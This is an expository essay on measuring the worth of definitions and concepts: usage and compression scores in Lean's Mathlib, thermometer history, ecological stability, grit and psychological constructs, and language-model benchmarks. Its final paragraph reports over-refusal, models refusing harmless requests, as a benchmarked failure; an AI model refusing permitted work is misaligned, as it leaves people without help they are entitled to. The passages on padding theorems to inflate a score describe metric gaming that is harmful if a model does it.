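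Even for theorems, the features could not choose well between close variants. Gangloff had a language model write weaker, more general, more specialized and trivial versions of known results, then ranked each original against its proved variants. The features ranked the original first in 55% of cases. This fell to 33% without the preceding text of the file, which leads up to the original. A random choice would have succeeded in 21% of cases. A system that proposes definitions is likely to face the same difficulty, because it can produce many slightly different versions of each one.

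### Definitions depend on use

Mathlib's documentation also lists main definitions. Of the 43,306 definitions that people wrote by hand, 2,735 appear in these lists. Gangloff computed the same features for them, with the type of object that a definition introduces in place of the statement, and the expression that defines it in place of the proof. The pattern was the reverse of the one for theorems:

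| Score | AUROC for main results | AUROC for main definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante features | 0.783 | 0.609 |
| Usage features | 0.581 | 0.677 |
| Model judge | 0.759 | 0.549 |

The judge, a language model from 2024, did barely better than guessing on definitions. Newer models may well do better. The grading scale also didn't help, because a grader looking for famous mathematics can easily miss a definition that is merely useful.

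Gangloff also took the weights that the statistical model had learned on marked theorems and applied them to definitions. These weights scored 0.522, compared with 0.682 for weights learned on definitions. Usage had a weight of +0.02 for theorems and +0.69 for definitions. The weights for novelty and for drawing on several subfields changed sign. An AI developer who scored new definitions by what makes theorems interesting would therefore get a nearly random ranking.

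All the features together reached 0.682, and usage alone reached 0.677, so once we know how people have used a definition, its form adds very little to our ability to tell whether it is a main one.

Gangloff also took 7,577 definitions that existed on 1 July 2024 and counted how often each name appeared in the library then and in the later version. The test was to predict which definitions would be in the most-used tenth and which would be in the tenth whose use grew most. Adding the ex-ante features to the July 2024 counts did not improve the first forecast (a change of −0.002) and improved the second by at most 0.013, which is within the margin of error.

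Gangloff concludes that the form of a definition does not anticipate its use. The test supports a narrower claim, because the forecast already included each definition's 2024 usage count. If a good form helps a definition attract its first users, that count already reflects the help, and form has nothing left to add. Testing what form predicts by itself would require scoring definitions when they enter the library, before they have a usage count, and measuring their use later. For now, the nearest evidence is the 0.609 for ex-ante features, which is only slightly better than guessing.

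Gangloff advises putting a new definition on probation, trying to build theorems on it, and deciding whether to keep it once it has a record of use. People who write formal mathematics have reached a similar view from experience. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (2025) warns that it is hard to know which properties a definition needs without experimenting, and recommends picking a definition and expecting to revise it. In a graph theory library it describes, an early definition was a necessary step towards a more suitable one. Gangloff does not say how long the probation should last or what record of use is good enough to keep the definition.

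### How the two studies fit together

Li and colleagues showed that ranking by usage count places the reflexivity of equality near the top of mathematics, while Gangloff found that usage is the best available guide to which definitions matter. Both findings can be right because the two studies counted and compared different things.

Before counting, Gangloff removed most of the supporting code, namely the declarations that Lean generates automatically and whole directories of infrastructure, including the one that contains the reflexivity of equality. Only hand-written declarations counted as users.

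The comparison was also made within subfields, using each definition's rank instead of its raw count. Suppose a definition in probability theory has 60 uses. That is few compared with the 26,637 uses of the real numbers, but if nearly all the other definitions in probability have fewer than 20, it ranks near the top of its subfield.

Counting uses probably works for definitions and fails for theorems because the two do different jobs. A theorem can be the end of a line of work, and main results often come at the end of a file, so a theorem with no uses may still be the whole purpose of its file. But nobody can state a theorem about a concept without using its definition, directly or through other definitions, so if a definition has no uses, nobody has proved anything about it. This fits Frege's requirement that a fruitful definition occur in proofs. Li and colleagues found that definitions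 have 58 uses on average and theorems only 5.5.

Usage is still an imprecise measure after filtering and ranking. An AUROC of 0.677 means that the usage score misorders a main definition and an ordinary one from the same subfield about a third of the time. The count also includes routine uses. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, describe a definition and the basic results about it as a single module of a Lean library, so a definition usually picks up some uses from those results before anyone has found a purpose for it elsewhere.

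### Labels, survivors and incentives

Gangloff's result depends on treating a place in a list of main definitions as a sign of value, but the people who write these lists may partly be recording use. If a contributor writes a file with four definitions and 30 theorems, and 25 of the theorems are about one definition, the contributor will naturally list that one. Usage would then predict which definitions are listed even if no later work built on the file. Counting only uses in other files, or only uses added after the documentation was written, would make the test more convincing. Reviewers and contributors may also favour familiar mathematics, as Gangloff acknowledges, and Mathlib consists mostly of undergraduate and classical graduate material.

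Both studies also describe a library from which people have already removed many of the failures. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) reports that generalisations, rewrites and reorganisations of existing material are "exceedingly common". A definition that someone tried for a month and then replaced with a better one doesn't appear in a later snapshot, so we can't compare it with the definitions that lasted. It may still have been fruitful, like the early definition in the graph theory library, even though no uses of it remain.

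Heavy use also doesn't guarantee that a declaration will last. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, written with the AI system Claude. Volunteers consolidated it, and within a week a rewritten version of under half a million lines had replaced it as the community's main version. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) traced individual declarations from the consolidated version to the rewritten one. Of the 5,507 declarations that at least 100 other files had used, 17 survived. Declarations were matched by name and by the wording of their statements, so some of the same mathematics may survive in a different form. Still, thousands of declarations had high usage counts because of how one proof was organised, and a different proof of the same theorem did not need them in that form.

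Usage patterns also vary with who writes a library and why. Asher and Pellegrino compared Mathlib with two other human-written libraries and four that AI systems wrote with little human review. Declarations used exactly once made up 31% of the text in Mathlib, 36% and 43% in the other human-written libraries, and between 37% and 61% in the AI-written ones. AI systems marked 14% to 37% of their declarations as private, which prevents other files from using them, while people marked at most 4%. The libraries also differ in age, subject and purpose, so AI authorship may not explain every difference. But a usage count that is ordinary in Mathlib could be exceptional in an AI-written library, and weights learned on one may not suit the other.

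Mathlib's contributors weren't rewarded for high usage scores when they chose their definitions, so the library is a good place to learn what use normally indicates. But we can't learn from it how the count would behave if people or programs were trying to raise it. A program could raise the count by adding trivial theorems that use its definition, or by setting the definition up so that Lean's compiler inserts it automatically.

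Some systems already select definitions by how often they occur. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes AI agents that translate research papers into Lean and build a shared library. After each batch, one agent groups definitions that express the same idea, looks at how different papers use them, and prioritizes those that recur often. In one case, two papers from 2001 and 2003 had each defined the same kind of enlargement, and the agents proposed a single shared version. Counting separate papers is safer than counting theorems, since a definition can't score well just because one project mentions it hundreds of times. But this safeguard depends on the papers being independent, and a system that also wrote the papers could inflate a definition's count by using it in more of them.

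## Measuring how much a definition shortens statements and proofs

A usage count gives a definition the same credit for every use, whether the term replaces a page of conditions or two words. We can correct this by counting how much text the definition saves. Saving text is also closer to the reason people make definitions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes abstraction as a way to handle a complicated construction as if it were one object.

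### Counting the tokens saved

Suppose mathematicians keep writing the same phrase of 20 tokens (words or symbols), and someone introduces a one-token name for it. Each use of the name saves 19 tokens. Introducing the name costs 21 tokens, 20 for the phrase and one for the name itself. After n uses, the total saving is

19n − 21.

The definition adds 2 tokens if it is used once, saves 17 if it is used twice, and saves 1,879 if it is used 100 times. *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Whitammer, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that a new symbol helps compress a text if people use it more than once. This holds for phrases of at least four tokens, but a name for a three-token phrase only breaks even at the second use.

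Now suppose the name is used only once, in a theorem that every number of this kind is less than 1,000. The author then adds theorems that every such number is less than 1,001, less than 1,002, and so on, until there are 100 theorems. The formula again gives a saving of 1,879 tokens, because the 100 theorems would be even longer without the name. But 99 of them are unnecessary, since they follow from the first, and adding them has made the library longer.

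To prevent this, we have to choose the body of mathematics before we score the definition, and someone other than the proposer should make that choice. Adding extra theorems then doesn't raise the definition's score.

Even with a fixed text, a definition can save space by abbreviating a common phrase that doesn't express an idea worth naming. Papers on group theory often contain some version of "let G be a finite group and let p be a prime that divides the order of G". A one-word name for this sentence would save a lot of text but teach readers nothing. Hiding part of the text from the proposer wouldn't prevent this, since the same sentence would appear in the hidden part too.

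### Place notation as a model of mathematics

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression Is All You Need* that compressibility separates the mathematics people discover and value from the far larger mass of valid deductions. Their model case is the way we write numbers.

If our only symbol were 1, we would need 3,724 of them to write 3,724. With extra symbols for ten, a hundred and a thousand, we need 16: three thousands, seven hundreds, two tens and four ones. Defining a symbol for the next power of ten lets us write numbers ten times as large with at most nine more symbols. The range of numbers we can write this way therefore grows exponentially with the number of definitions.

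A longer list would compress numbers even more. Every whole number is a sum of at most four squares, so with a symbol for each square we could write any number using at most four symbols. But to reach a million we would have to learn roughly a thousand symbols instead of six. A score that counted only the length of the result would rank the squares higher, so it also has to count the length of each definition, like the 21 tokens above. People also have to remember each definition, and counting its length once may greatly understate that effort.

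Short lists of definitions don't always work this well. Aksenov and colleagues also studied strings of letters that can't be rearranged. If the number of abbreviations of each length grows only polynomially with the length, the hardest strings shrink by at most a constant factor, because there are too many different strings. The researchers expect most of formal mathematics to resist compression similarly. For example, they believe that for a typical long logical formula that no assignment of true and false can satisfy, every proof that it can't be satisfied has to check an enormous number of cases, whatever definitions we adopt.

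To find out which model is closer to human mathematics, Aksenov and colleagues measured three quantities in Mathlib:

- The wrapped length of a definition or theorem is the number of tokens in it as people wrote it.
- The unwrapped length is the number of primitive symbols left after we replace every defined term and every cited theorem by its full content, again and again, until nothing remains to expand.
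- The depth is the length of the longest chain of references from the definition or theorem down to the primitives.

If we define each power of ten as ten copies of the one before, the definition of a thousand has a wrapped length of 10, an unwrapped length of 1,000 and a depth of 3. The definition of a million has the same wrapped length, but its unwrapped length is 1,000,000 and its depth is 6.

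Mathlib follows the same pattern. In the version of October 2025, which has about 464,000 elements, the median wrapped length stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens as the depth rises from 0 to 300, while the median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level. The longest element, a theorem in algebraic geometry, takes about 600 lines as written and expands to about 10^104 primitive symbols, according to Barkeshli and colleagues.

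This is good evidence that mathematicians depend heavily on nested definitions and theorems, but weaker evidence that the pattern identifies valuable mathematics, because a worthless library can have it too. For example, let A1 be the pair (0, 0), let A2 be the pair (A1, A1), and so on. Every definition is equally short, but A100 expands to about 10^30 zeros.

### Definitions without their theorems

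The model's special symbols are the powers of ten. To find their counterparts in Mathlib, Aksenov and colleagues first counted every element that isn't primitive, but they put little weight on this choice because Mathlib contains many abbreviations and trivial special cases. They then counted only definition-like elements, such as those that introduce a property or a kind of object, and found that these gave little compression.

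This result is a problem for scoring definitions by compression. It suggests that most of the shortening comes from theorems, because citing a theorem saves repeating its entire proof, while using a defined term saves only a phrase. But the comparison undervalues definitions, because most of a definition's purpose is to make theorems possible. People can't state or cite a theorem about groups until someone has defined a group.

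Aksenov and colleagues give the filter as an example of a concept that compresses a great deal. Mathlib uses filters to treat many kinds of limit at once. A function can approach a value as its input approaches a point, approaches it from one side, or grows without bound, and textbooks often define these cases separately. If there are five kinds of behaviour for the input and five for the output, there are 25 definitions of a limit and 125 versions of the theorem for combining the limits of two functions applied one after the other. With filters, one definition and one theorem cover them all.

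The token formula would miss most of this saving. It works only when a new term replaces one recurring phrase, but filters replace many phrases that look different. To measure the benefit, someone first has to notice that the 125 theorems are versions of one theorem and then rewrite the library accordingly.

### Aksenov and colleagues' measures of interest

Aksenov and colleagues turned their lengths into scores that an AI system could use to decide which parts of mathematics to explore. Each element u has a statement S and a body B. For a theorem, the body is the proof. For a definition, the statement gives the type of thing that u introduces, and the body is the expression that defines it. Write U for unwrapped length and W for wrapped length, where the wrapped length may use every named element except u itself. The first score, reductive compression, is

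T₀(u) = [U(S) + U(B)] / [W(S) + W(B)].

The numerator is the length of the whole element in primitive symbols, and the denominator is its length as written. A high T₀ means that existing definitions and theorems have shortened u a great deal. It doesn't mean that u shortens anything else. Some very minor elements of Mathlib have enormous scores:

| Element | Tokens as written | Primitive symbols | T₀ |
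|---|---|---|---|
| Zero is infinitesimal | 8 | 3.6 × 10^31 | about 5 × 10^30 |
| The projection from a vector bundle is an open map | 7 | 10^48 | about 10^47 |
| A bump function (a smooth function that is zero outside a small region) is integrable | 9 | 2 × 10^54 | about 2 × 10^53 |

In each case the length comes from the underlying theory. Anyone could get a similar score by giving a deep theorem a second name. Aksenov and colleagues intend T₀ partly as a guide to regions, with a program tracking the average T₀ as it explores. They warn that this may lead the program towards abstraction, which nobody should pursue for its own sake. A program could keep raising the score by nesting pairs of zeros, since each new pair nearly doubles it.

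The second score, deductive compression, compares the body with the statement, both as written:

I₀(u) = W(B) / W(S).

A theorem with a statement of 20 tokens and a proof of 2,000 tokens scores 100. The formula rewards short statements with long proofs because citing such a theorem saves a lot of work. It makes little sense for definitions. Lean users normally define groups, categories and topological spaces with structure declarations, which score 0 because they have no body. When a definition does have a body, a needlessly complicated version scores higher than a simple one with the same meaning.

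Even for theorems, a high I₀ can be misleading. Aksenov and colleagues give a counterexample, which they credit to the logician Sam Buss, using the theorem that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed that if the system is consistent and sufficiently rich, any proof of this theorem within the system needs at least on the order of √k symbols, whatever definitions are used. If k is 10^100, the statement is still short, but its proof needs at least about 10^50 symbols. Aksenov and colleagues take k from the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the ratio of proof length to statement length becomes enormous.

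There is one such theorem for every k, and few people would care about any one of them. Nobody could write out the proofs for the largest values, but a program can work without them. When k is 10^12, the bound is on the order of a million symbols, which a computer can handle easily.

Other researchers have used nearly the same ratio. Gangloff credits the ratio of proof length to statement length to Patel, Rammal and colleagues' *Learning to Discover Interesting Mathematics* (2026), and reports that they checked it against how much a theorem compresses a library. They also noted that the ratio doesn't capture the value of connecting distant fields. On its own, the ratio predicted Mathlib's main theorems with an AUROC of 0.685, well below the score for Gangloff's combined features. Gangloff gives counterexamples in both directions. A routine calculation can have a short statement and a long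 proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

### Adding the role of an element in the library

Because the consistency theorems are so isolated, Aksenov and colleagues suggest also giving credit to elements that support other valuable mathematics. They start by combining the two scores, after rescaling them to a similar size:

J₀(u) = βT₀(u) + (1 − β)I₀(u),

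where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of each. Then they adapt PageRank. Imagine a reader who moves around the library at random. From an element u, the reader goes to an element v with probability

P(u → v) = α × r(u, v)/R(u) + (1 − α) × J₀(v)/Z.

Here r(u, v) is the number of times u refers to v, and R(u) is the total number of references in u. With probability α, the reader follows one of the references in u, chosen at random. Otherwise the reader jumps to some element of the library, landing on v with probability J₀(v)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the J₀ scores. The final score, I₁(v), is the fraction of time the reader spends at v in the long run.

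For example, suppose α is 0.85, three of the ten references in u are to v, and v has 1% of the total J₀. The reader moves from u to v with probability 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.01, or about 0.26, almost all of which comes from the references.

The jumps are necessary because references always lead downwards, so a reader who only followed references would get stuck at the primitives. Aksenov and colleagues expect that α will need tuning, since a bad value could put nearly all the weight on the axioms or on the few elements with the highest J₀. They leave a systematic comparison with human judgments to future work. In Li and colleagues' ranking, ordinary PageRank gave high scores to Lean's machinery for numerals, and weighting the jumps by J₀ wouldn't stop the reader from following references to that machinery.

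The refinement adds nothing for a new definition, because no element refers to the definition yet. The reader can reach it only by jumping, so its I₁ is proportional to its J₀. The library's structure affects the score only after people use the definition, and the author can then raise the score by adding references.

### Compressing everything that is provable

Bengio and Whitammer proposed the set of all provable statements as a target, which no author could pad. On their account, a new theorem is useful to the extent that adding it to a library makes the library a better summary of that set. A good library is short, and many provable statements outside it can be derived from it in at most k steps, for some small k.

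A trivial variant of a known theorem gets no credit under this measure, because it makes the library longer without bringing other statements any closer. Joining many theorems into one with "and" doesn't help either, because the new statement is about as long as the separate ones combined.

Bengio and Whitammer acknowledge that nobody can compute the score. They suggest approximations, including how and how often people use a theorem, which has the same weaknesses as usage counts. A more promising suggestion of theirs is to train a program on part of a library such as Mathlib, hide the rest, and measure how well the program predicts which unseen statements are provable before it attempts any proofs. One could adapt this to a definition by training two copies of the program, one with the definition and one without it.

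The test needs a rule for choosing the unseen statements. Most provable statements are as dull as "no blip is equal to 2", so a definition that helped with a random sample might be useless to mathematicians. A sample from Mathlib would instead favour definitions that suit the mathematics already there. Like the weights in the sum for F(D), the choice of sample determines how much each kind of statement counts, and it is just as hard to justify.

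Barkeshli and colleagues propose a score that is harder to raise by bad writing. They define the efficiency of a proposition P as

E(P) = m(P) / l(P).

Here l(P) is the length of the shortest statement of P, and m(P) is the complexity of its simplest proof, measured as the total length of all the statements in that proof. Since m(P) refers to the simplest proof, an author can't increase it by padding. But m(P) can't be computed in general, so in practice we have to use the simplest proof found so far, and the score can fall whenever somebody finds a simpler one. The consistency theorems still have enormous efficiency, because even their simplest proofs are long.

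Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a good definition may greatly reduce the complexity of many statements of high interest. This is closer to what we want because it credits a definition for its effect on other mathematics, though we again have to decide which statements are interesting. They say that how to reward a system for creating abstractions is an open problem.

### Shorter proofs can be harder to find

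Barkeshli and colleagues also describe a drawback of new definitions and theorems that text length doesn't measure. Each one gives a prover another option to try at each step. If there are b options at each step and the proof has D steps, a blind search takes time roughly proportional to b^D.

Suppose a prover has 10 options at each step and a proof takes 12 steps, so the search covers 10^12 possibilities. A definition that shortens the proof to 8 steps but raises the number of options to 11 reduces the search to about 2 × 10^8 possibilities. But for another 12-step proof that the definition doesn't shorten, the search grows to about 3 × 10^12, three times as many as before. Real provers, human or machine, ignore most of their options, so the extra option slows them less than this. Still, a definition that saves text in a few places can slow the search for proofs in the rest of the library,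 and counting tokens doesn't measure that slowdown.

The measured saving also depends on the prover's automation. Lean has commands that carry out many routine steps. Aksenov and colleagues count such a command as a single token, because counting the references it generates would mostly measure the automation. But under this rule, a better command can shorten thousands of proofs that use no new definition. It can also make a useful definition look redundant, because the proofs are now short without it.

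### Scoring a definition that nobody has used

Rewriting existing mathematics with a new definition shows how much text the definition saves, but the comparison needs a control. Revising an old proof is likely to shorten it even without a new concept, so the same person or program should put equal effort into a rewrite that doesn't use the definition.

If the definition still greatly shortens proofs that its proposer hadn't seen, and does more than abbreviate a stock phrase, that is good evidence that it captures something that recurs. The Legendre symbol would have done well on such a test, since it shortened both the law of quadratic reciprocity and its proof.

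A poor result is much harder to interpret. The two definitions of a prime number pick out the same ordinary numbers, so every statement about ordinary primes is the same length under either. The proofs differ a little, since anyone who starts from one definition has to prove once that it agrees with the other. The large difference appears only in other number systems, which a test collection drawn from ordinary arithmetic doesn't include. Testing on old mathematics favours definitions that tidy up what people already know, and the score can't include theorems that nobody has yet thought to state.

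Some theoretical work supports treating early savings as a sign of later ones. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, define interestingness as a forecast of how much further an object can be compressed. They prove, under certain assumptions about which programs are likely, that expected progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was, and experiments with three kinds of universal computation gave consistent results. If this carries over to mathematics, a definition that has just shortened several proofs deserves more attention than one that last did so long ago. But their results concern abstract computation, and this kind of forecast can't be made for a definition that hasn't yet shortened anything.

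*Peano* (2022) describes a program that learns proof strategies and counts a strategy as useful if it would have helped with many past problems. People can sometimes judge a strategy's usefulness without such a record, and the paper contrasts its program with the reaction to Paul Erdős's lower bound on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(s) is the smallest group size that guarantees either s people who all know each other or s who are all strangers. Erdős showed that R(s) is large by deciding at random who knows whom in a fairly large group and proving there is some chance that neither kind of set occurs. An arrangement with neither must therefore exist, even though he hadn't constructed it.

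Mathematicians developed this argument into the probabilistic method, which they now use throughout combinatorics. *Peano* suggests that the single example was enough to show most of them its promise. A compression score at that point would have been based on one use, which in the token example is a loss of two.

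## Use in experiments

A mathematician can test a definition by writing proofs with it, but an empirical scientist also needs a way to measure what the definition describes. If scientists measure it in several ways, the results should roughly agree. The measurements should also help predict something that existing concepts don't, a property psychologists call incremental validity.

A quicker way to score an empirical definition is to count the experiments that use it. But a concept can appear in thousands of experiments even though different measures of it give conflicting results and it leads to no new predictions.

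### Thermometers that disagreed

An early thermometer maker could mark the level of the liquid in melting ice and in boiling water, then divide the space between the marks into equal degrees. Suppose we make three thermometers this way, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, and number the degrees from 0 to 100. They agree at 0 and 100 because we set them to. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26, because each liquid's rate of expansion changes differently as it warms.

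Nobody could find out which thermometer liquid was most accurate by checking the true temperature, since thermometers were the only way to find it. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc mixed equal amounts of hot and cold water, expecting the mixture's temperature to be halfway between the two. Mercury thermometers came closest to the expected reading. But De Luc assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which he couldn't check without a thermometer he already trusted.

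In the 1840s Victor Regnault used a less demanding test. He compared thermometers of the same type, varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the kind of glass. The readings of mercury thermometers made from different glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and the scale he settled on is close to that of an air thermometer.

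People had also begun to use temperature to predict things that they couldn't predict with "warmer", such as how much a gas expands when heated by ten degrees. Thermometers also helped them distinguish temperature from quantity of heat, which they had treated as one concept. Joseph Black pointed out that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while its temperature stays constant, so the two can't be the same thing.

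Carnap used temperature as a model of a fruitful concept, but he only guessed at how people acquired the concept. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, finds little evidence for this guess, though he notes that it fits remarkably well with Hasok Chang's detailed history of temperature.

A count of experiments would have missed most of this. People took many readings with mercury thermometers, and each would have added to the count whether or not the instruments agreed. Regnault's comparisons were far fewer, but they did much more to show which instruments were reliable.

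### Two definitions of ecological stability

A concept can be easy to measure but weak in theory, or the other way round. Justus compares two ways ecologists have made the old idea of a "balance of nature" precise.

One comes from the mathematics of dynamic systems. Let x(t) list the abundance of each species in a community at time t, and let x* be an equilibrium. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

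if |x(t₀) − x*| < δ, then |x(t) − x*| < ε for all t ≥ t₀.

In other words, a small enough disturbance at time t₀ never carries the community far from equilibrium. The other definition, temporal stability, is due to the ecologist David Tilman. It takes the biomass of the species over some period and divides the average total by the standard deviation of the total:

S = (average total biomass) / (standard deviation of total biomass).

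Suppose a meadow has two species, each with an average biomass of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If they rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the total is 20 and S is 5. If they vary independently, a bad year for one is often an ordinary year for the other, so the standard deviation of the total falls to about 14 and S rises to about 7.

An ecologist can calculate S from field measurements. Lyapunov stability is much harder to test, because it concerns the response to a single disturbance over all later times, while real environments keep disturbing the community. Ecologists also seldom have accurate mathematical models of real communities, but when they do have a model, they can analyse it with the well-developed theory of Lyapunov stability. Temporal stability has no such theory. It also leaves out how a community responds to disturbance, which Justus considers essential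 to stability, so a meadow can score well after ten calm years and then collapse in its first drought.

Counting field studies would favour temporal stability, because studies of it are cheaper to run, and counting theorems would favour Lyapunov stability. Justus concludes that philosophers should broaden Carnap's notion of fruitfulness beyond general laws to include gains in testability, ease of measurement in the field, theoretical unification and mathematical rigour. The broader notion fits scientific practice better, but it involves several quantities and provides no way to weigh them against each other.

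### What a new concept adds

Psychologists have a standard way to check whether a new concept predicts anything that an old one doesn't. They first predict some outcome, such as school grades, from the old concept alone. Then they add the new concept and see how much better the prediction becomes. If R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a prediction accounts for, the gain is

ΔR² = R²(old and new together) − R²(old alone).

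Grit is a much-disputed case. The psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues introduced it as perseverance and consistency in pursuing long-term goals. It resembles conscientiousness, one of the five broad traits that many personality psychologists use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grit and conscientiousness each have a correlation of 0.3 with grades, so that either alone accounts for 9% of the variation in grades. If they were unrelated, together they would account for 18%. But if their correlation with each other is 0.8, together they account for only 10%, and grit adds one percentage point to what conscientiousness already explains. A researcher who reported only that grit predicts grades would make it look far more useful than that.

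Even the extra point may not show that grit is a separate trait. Every questionnaire has some random error, and two questionnaires about the same trait predict better than one because their errors partly cancel. With these numbers, the gain would be exactly one percentage point if both questionnaires measured the same trait with independent errors. A convincing test has to allow for error in how the old concept is measured.

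Findings on grit conflict. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* reports that Duckworth and her colleagues found that grit predicted success and performance after they adjusted for conscientiousness, but that critics have disputed, on conceptual and empirical grounds, whether grit and conscientiousness are distinct. *New wine in an old bottle* lists studies in which grit improved predictions of career success, career engagement and exercise, but judges the overall support for its incremental validity to be "at best mixed". A tally of experiments would count the studies on both sides equally, so a long dispute over whether a concept adds anything would raise its score.

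### Thousands of constructs, most of them rarely used

Psychologists use the word "construct" for a concept, such as self-esteem, that they can't observe directly and have to infer from answers or behaviour. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, cite an analysis of PsycTests, a database of the American Psychological Association, that found more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures.

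Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, looked at how often researchers reuse psychological measures. In the PsycInfo database, which records the tests used in each study, they found that researchers had used most measures only once or twice. A handful of tests had more than 10,000 uses. The widely used tests, such as the PHQ-9, a short questionnaire about depression, came almost entirely from clinical psychology.

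The researchers also used normalised entropy to check whether psychologists gradually settle on shared measures. Normalised entropy is near 0% when a few measures dominate a year's publications and near 100% when all measures are used equally. Entropy stayed fairly constant over time for both measures and constructs. The paper's title refers to an old joke that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes, because none of them wants to use anyone else's.

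Many of these measures also come with little evidence that they work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* describes a review of 35 articles that a leading journal of personality and social psychology published in 2014. The articles used 433 scales, about 12 each. They cited no validation study for about half of the scales, and reported no information about the quality of the measurement for one in five.

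A construct may be rarely used because it is new or suits a narrow purpose, so rare use doesn't prove that it is worthless. *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* argues that there are benign reasons for the variety of measures and that new ones help psychologists develop and validate theories. The history of the thermometer partly supports this, since Regnault needed several kinds of instrument to find out which agreed. But he compared them directly, and nobody makes that comparison if each research group uses its own questionnaire once and moves on.

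Elson and colleagues propose guidelines under which journals would require anyone who creates a measure for a study to show, in a separate sample, that the measure isn't redundant or that it has incremental validity. This would be a much stricter test than counting studies.

### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two measures with the same name must measure the same thing. In the test database that Elson and colleagues searched, 19 different tests are called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 are called "job satisfaction scale". The jangle fallacy is the opposite assumption, that two measures with different names must measure different things. For example, critics of grit suspect that it is conscientiousness under another name.

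In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (2025), Wulff and Mata looked for both mistakes in a public collection of personality questionnaires. They studied 459 scales, built from 4,452 statements such as "I enjoy thinking about things", and 277 names for what the scales measure. A language model turned each statement and name into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers then looked for pairs of scales with similar names but dissimilar statements, and pairs with dissimilar names but similar statements.

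They found 340 candidates for the jingle fallacy and 164 for the jangle fallacy. For instance, two scales called "orderliness" had little in common, because one was about leaving a mess and the other about disliking routine. A "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale shared seven statements.

The totals depend on how similar two texts must be to count as the same. Wulff and Mata set the thresholds by assuming that the collection contains between 5 and 100 distinct constructs, a choice they call arbitrary but principled. They also checked their similarity scores against people's answers. For questionnaires that weren't in the model's training data, the predicted correlations between scales correlated with the actual ones at 0.63 on average. This makes the method useful for finding suspicious pairs, but a researcher still has to examine each one.

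They used a computer to help regroup the scales under 68 names, a quarter of the original number, which cut the number of candidate fallacies by more than half. They couldn't remove both kinds of fallacy entirely, because merging names removes jangle errors but puts unlike scales together, and splitting names does the reverse. *Beyond redundancy* argues that psychologists have worried too much about duplicate constructs, which standard statistics can detect, and too little about shared names that hide real differences.

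A count of experiments is distorted when one name covers different things or different names cover the same thing. A program that searches for "orderliness" will count studies of tidiness together with studies of routine. A program that searches for "grit" will miss studies that measured much the same thing under the name "conscientiousness". Someone proposing a new definition could raise its count by giving it a popular name, or make an old idea look new by renaming it.

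### Benchmarks for language models

AI researchers face the same problem when they test language models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its developers usually present the score as a measure of something abstract, such as reasoning or safety. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well benchmarks support such claims. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search, a screening by a language model and a manual check left 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, and 29 experts assessed them.

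Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 52.2% of those definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested, because the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. Of all the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar concepts.

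These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A contested definition can also be good, since people can agree on a definition only after someone has proposed it.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks for the same concept agree. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. The rankings also didn't clearly distinguish reasoning from knowledge, because reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other.

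In a smaller group of benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Two benchmarks tended to give similar rankings if both used multiple choice, or if both used another language model to grade free answers.

In one widely reported test of bias, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on this test agreed better with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, but every experiment that uses the test would still count as an experiment on bias.

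The concept of over-refusal did better. Researchers introduced it to describe models that refuse harmless requests, which earlier tests of refusal couldn't detect. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher scores on refusal tended to have lower scores on over-refusal, so both kinds of test might measure a single tendency to refuse and score it in opposite directions. The concept is still useful, because a developer who looked only at refusal scores would think a model that refused everything was ideal.

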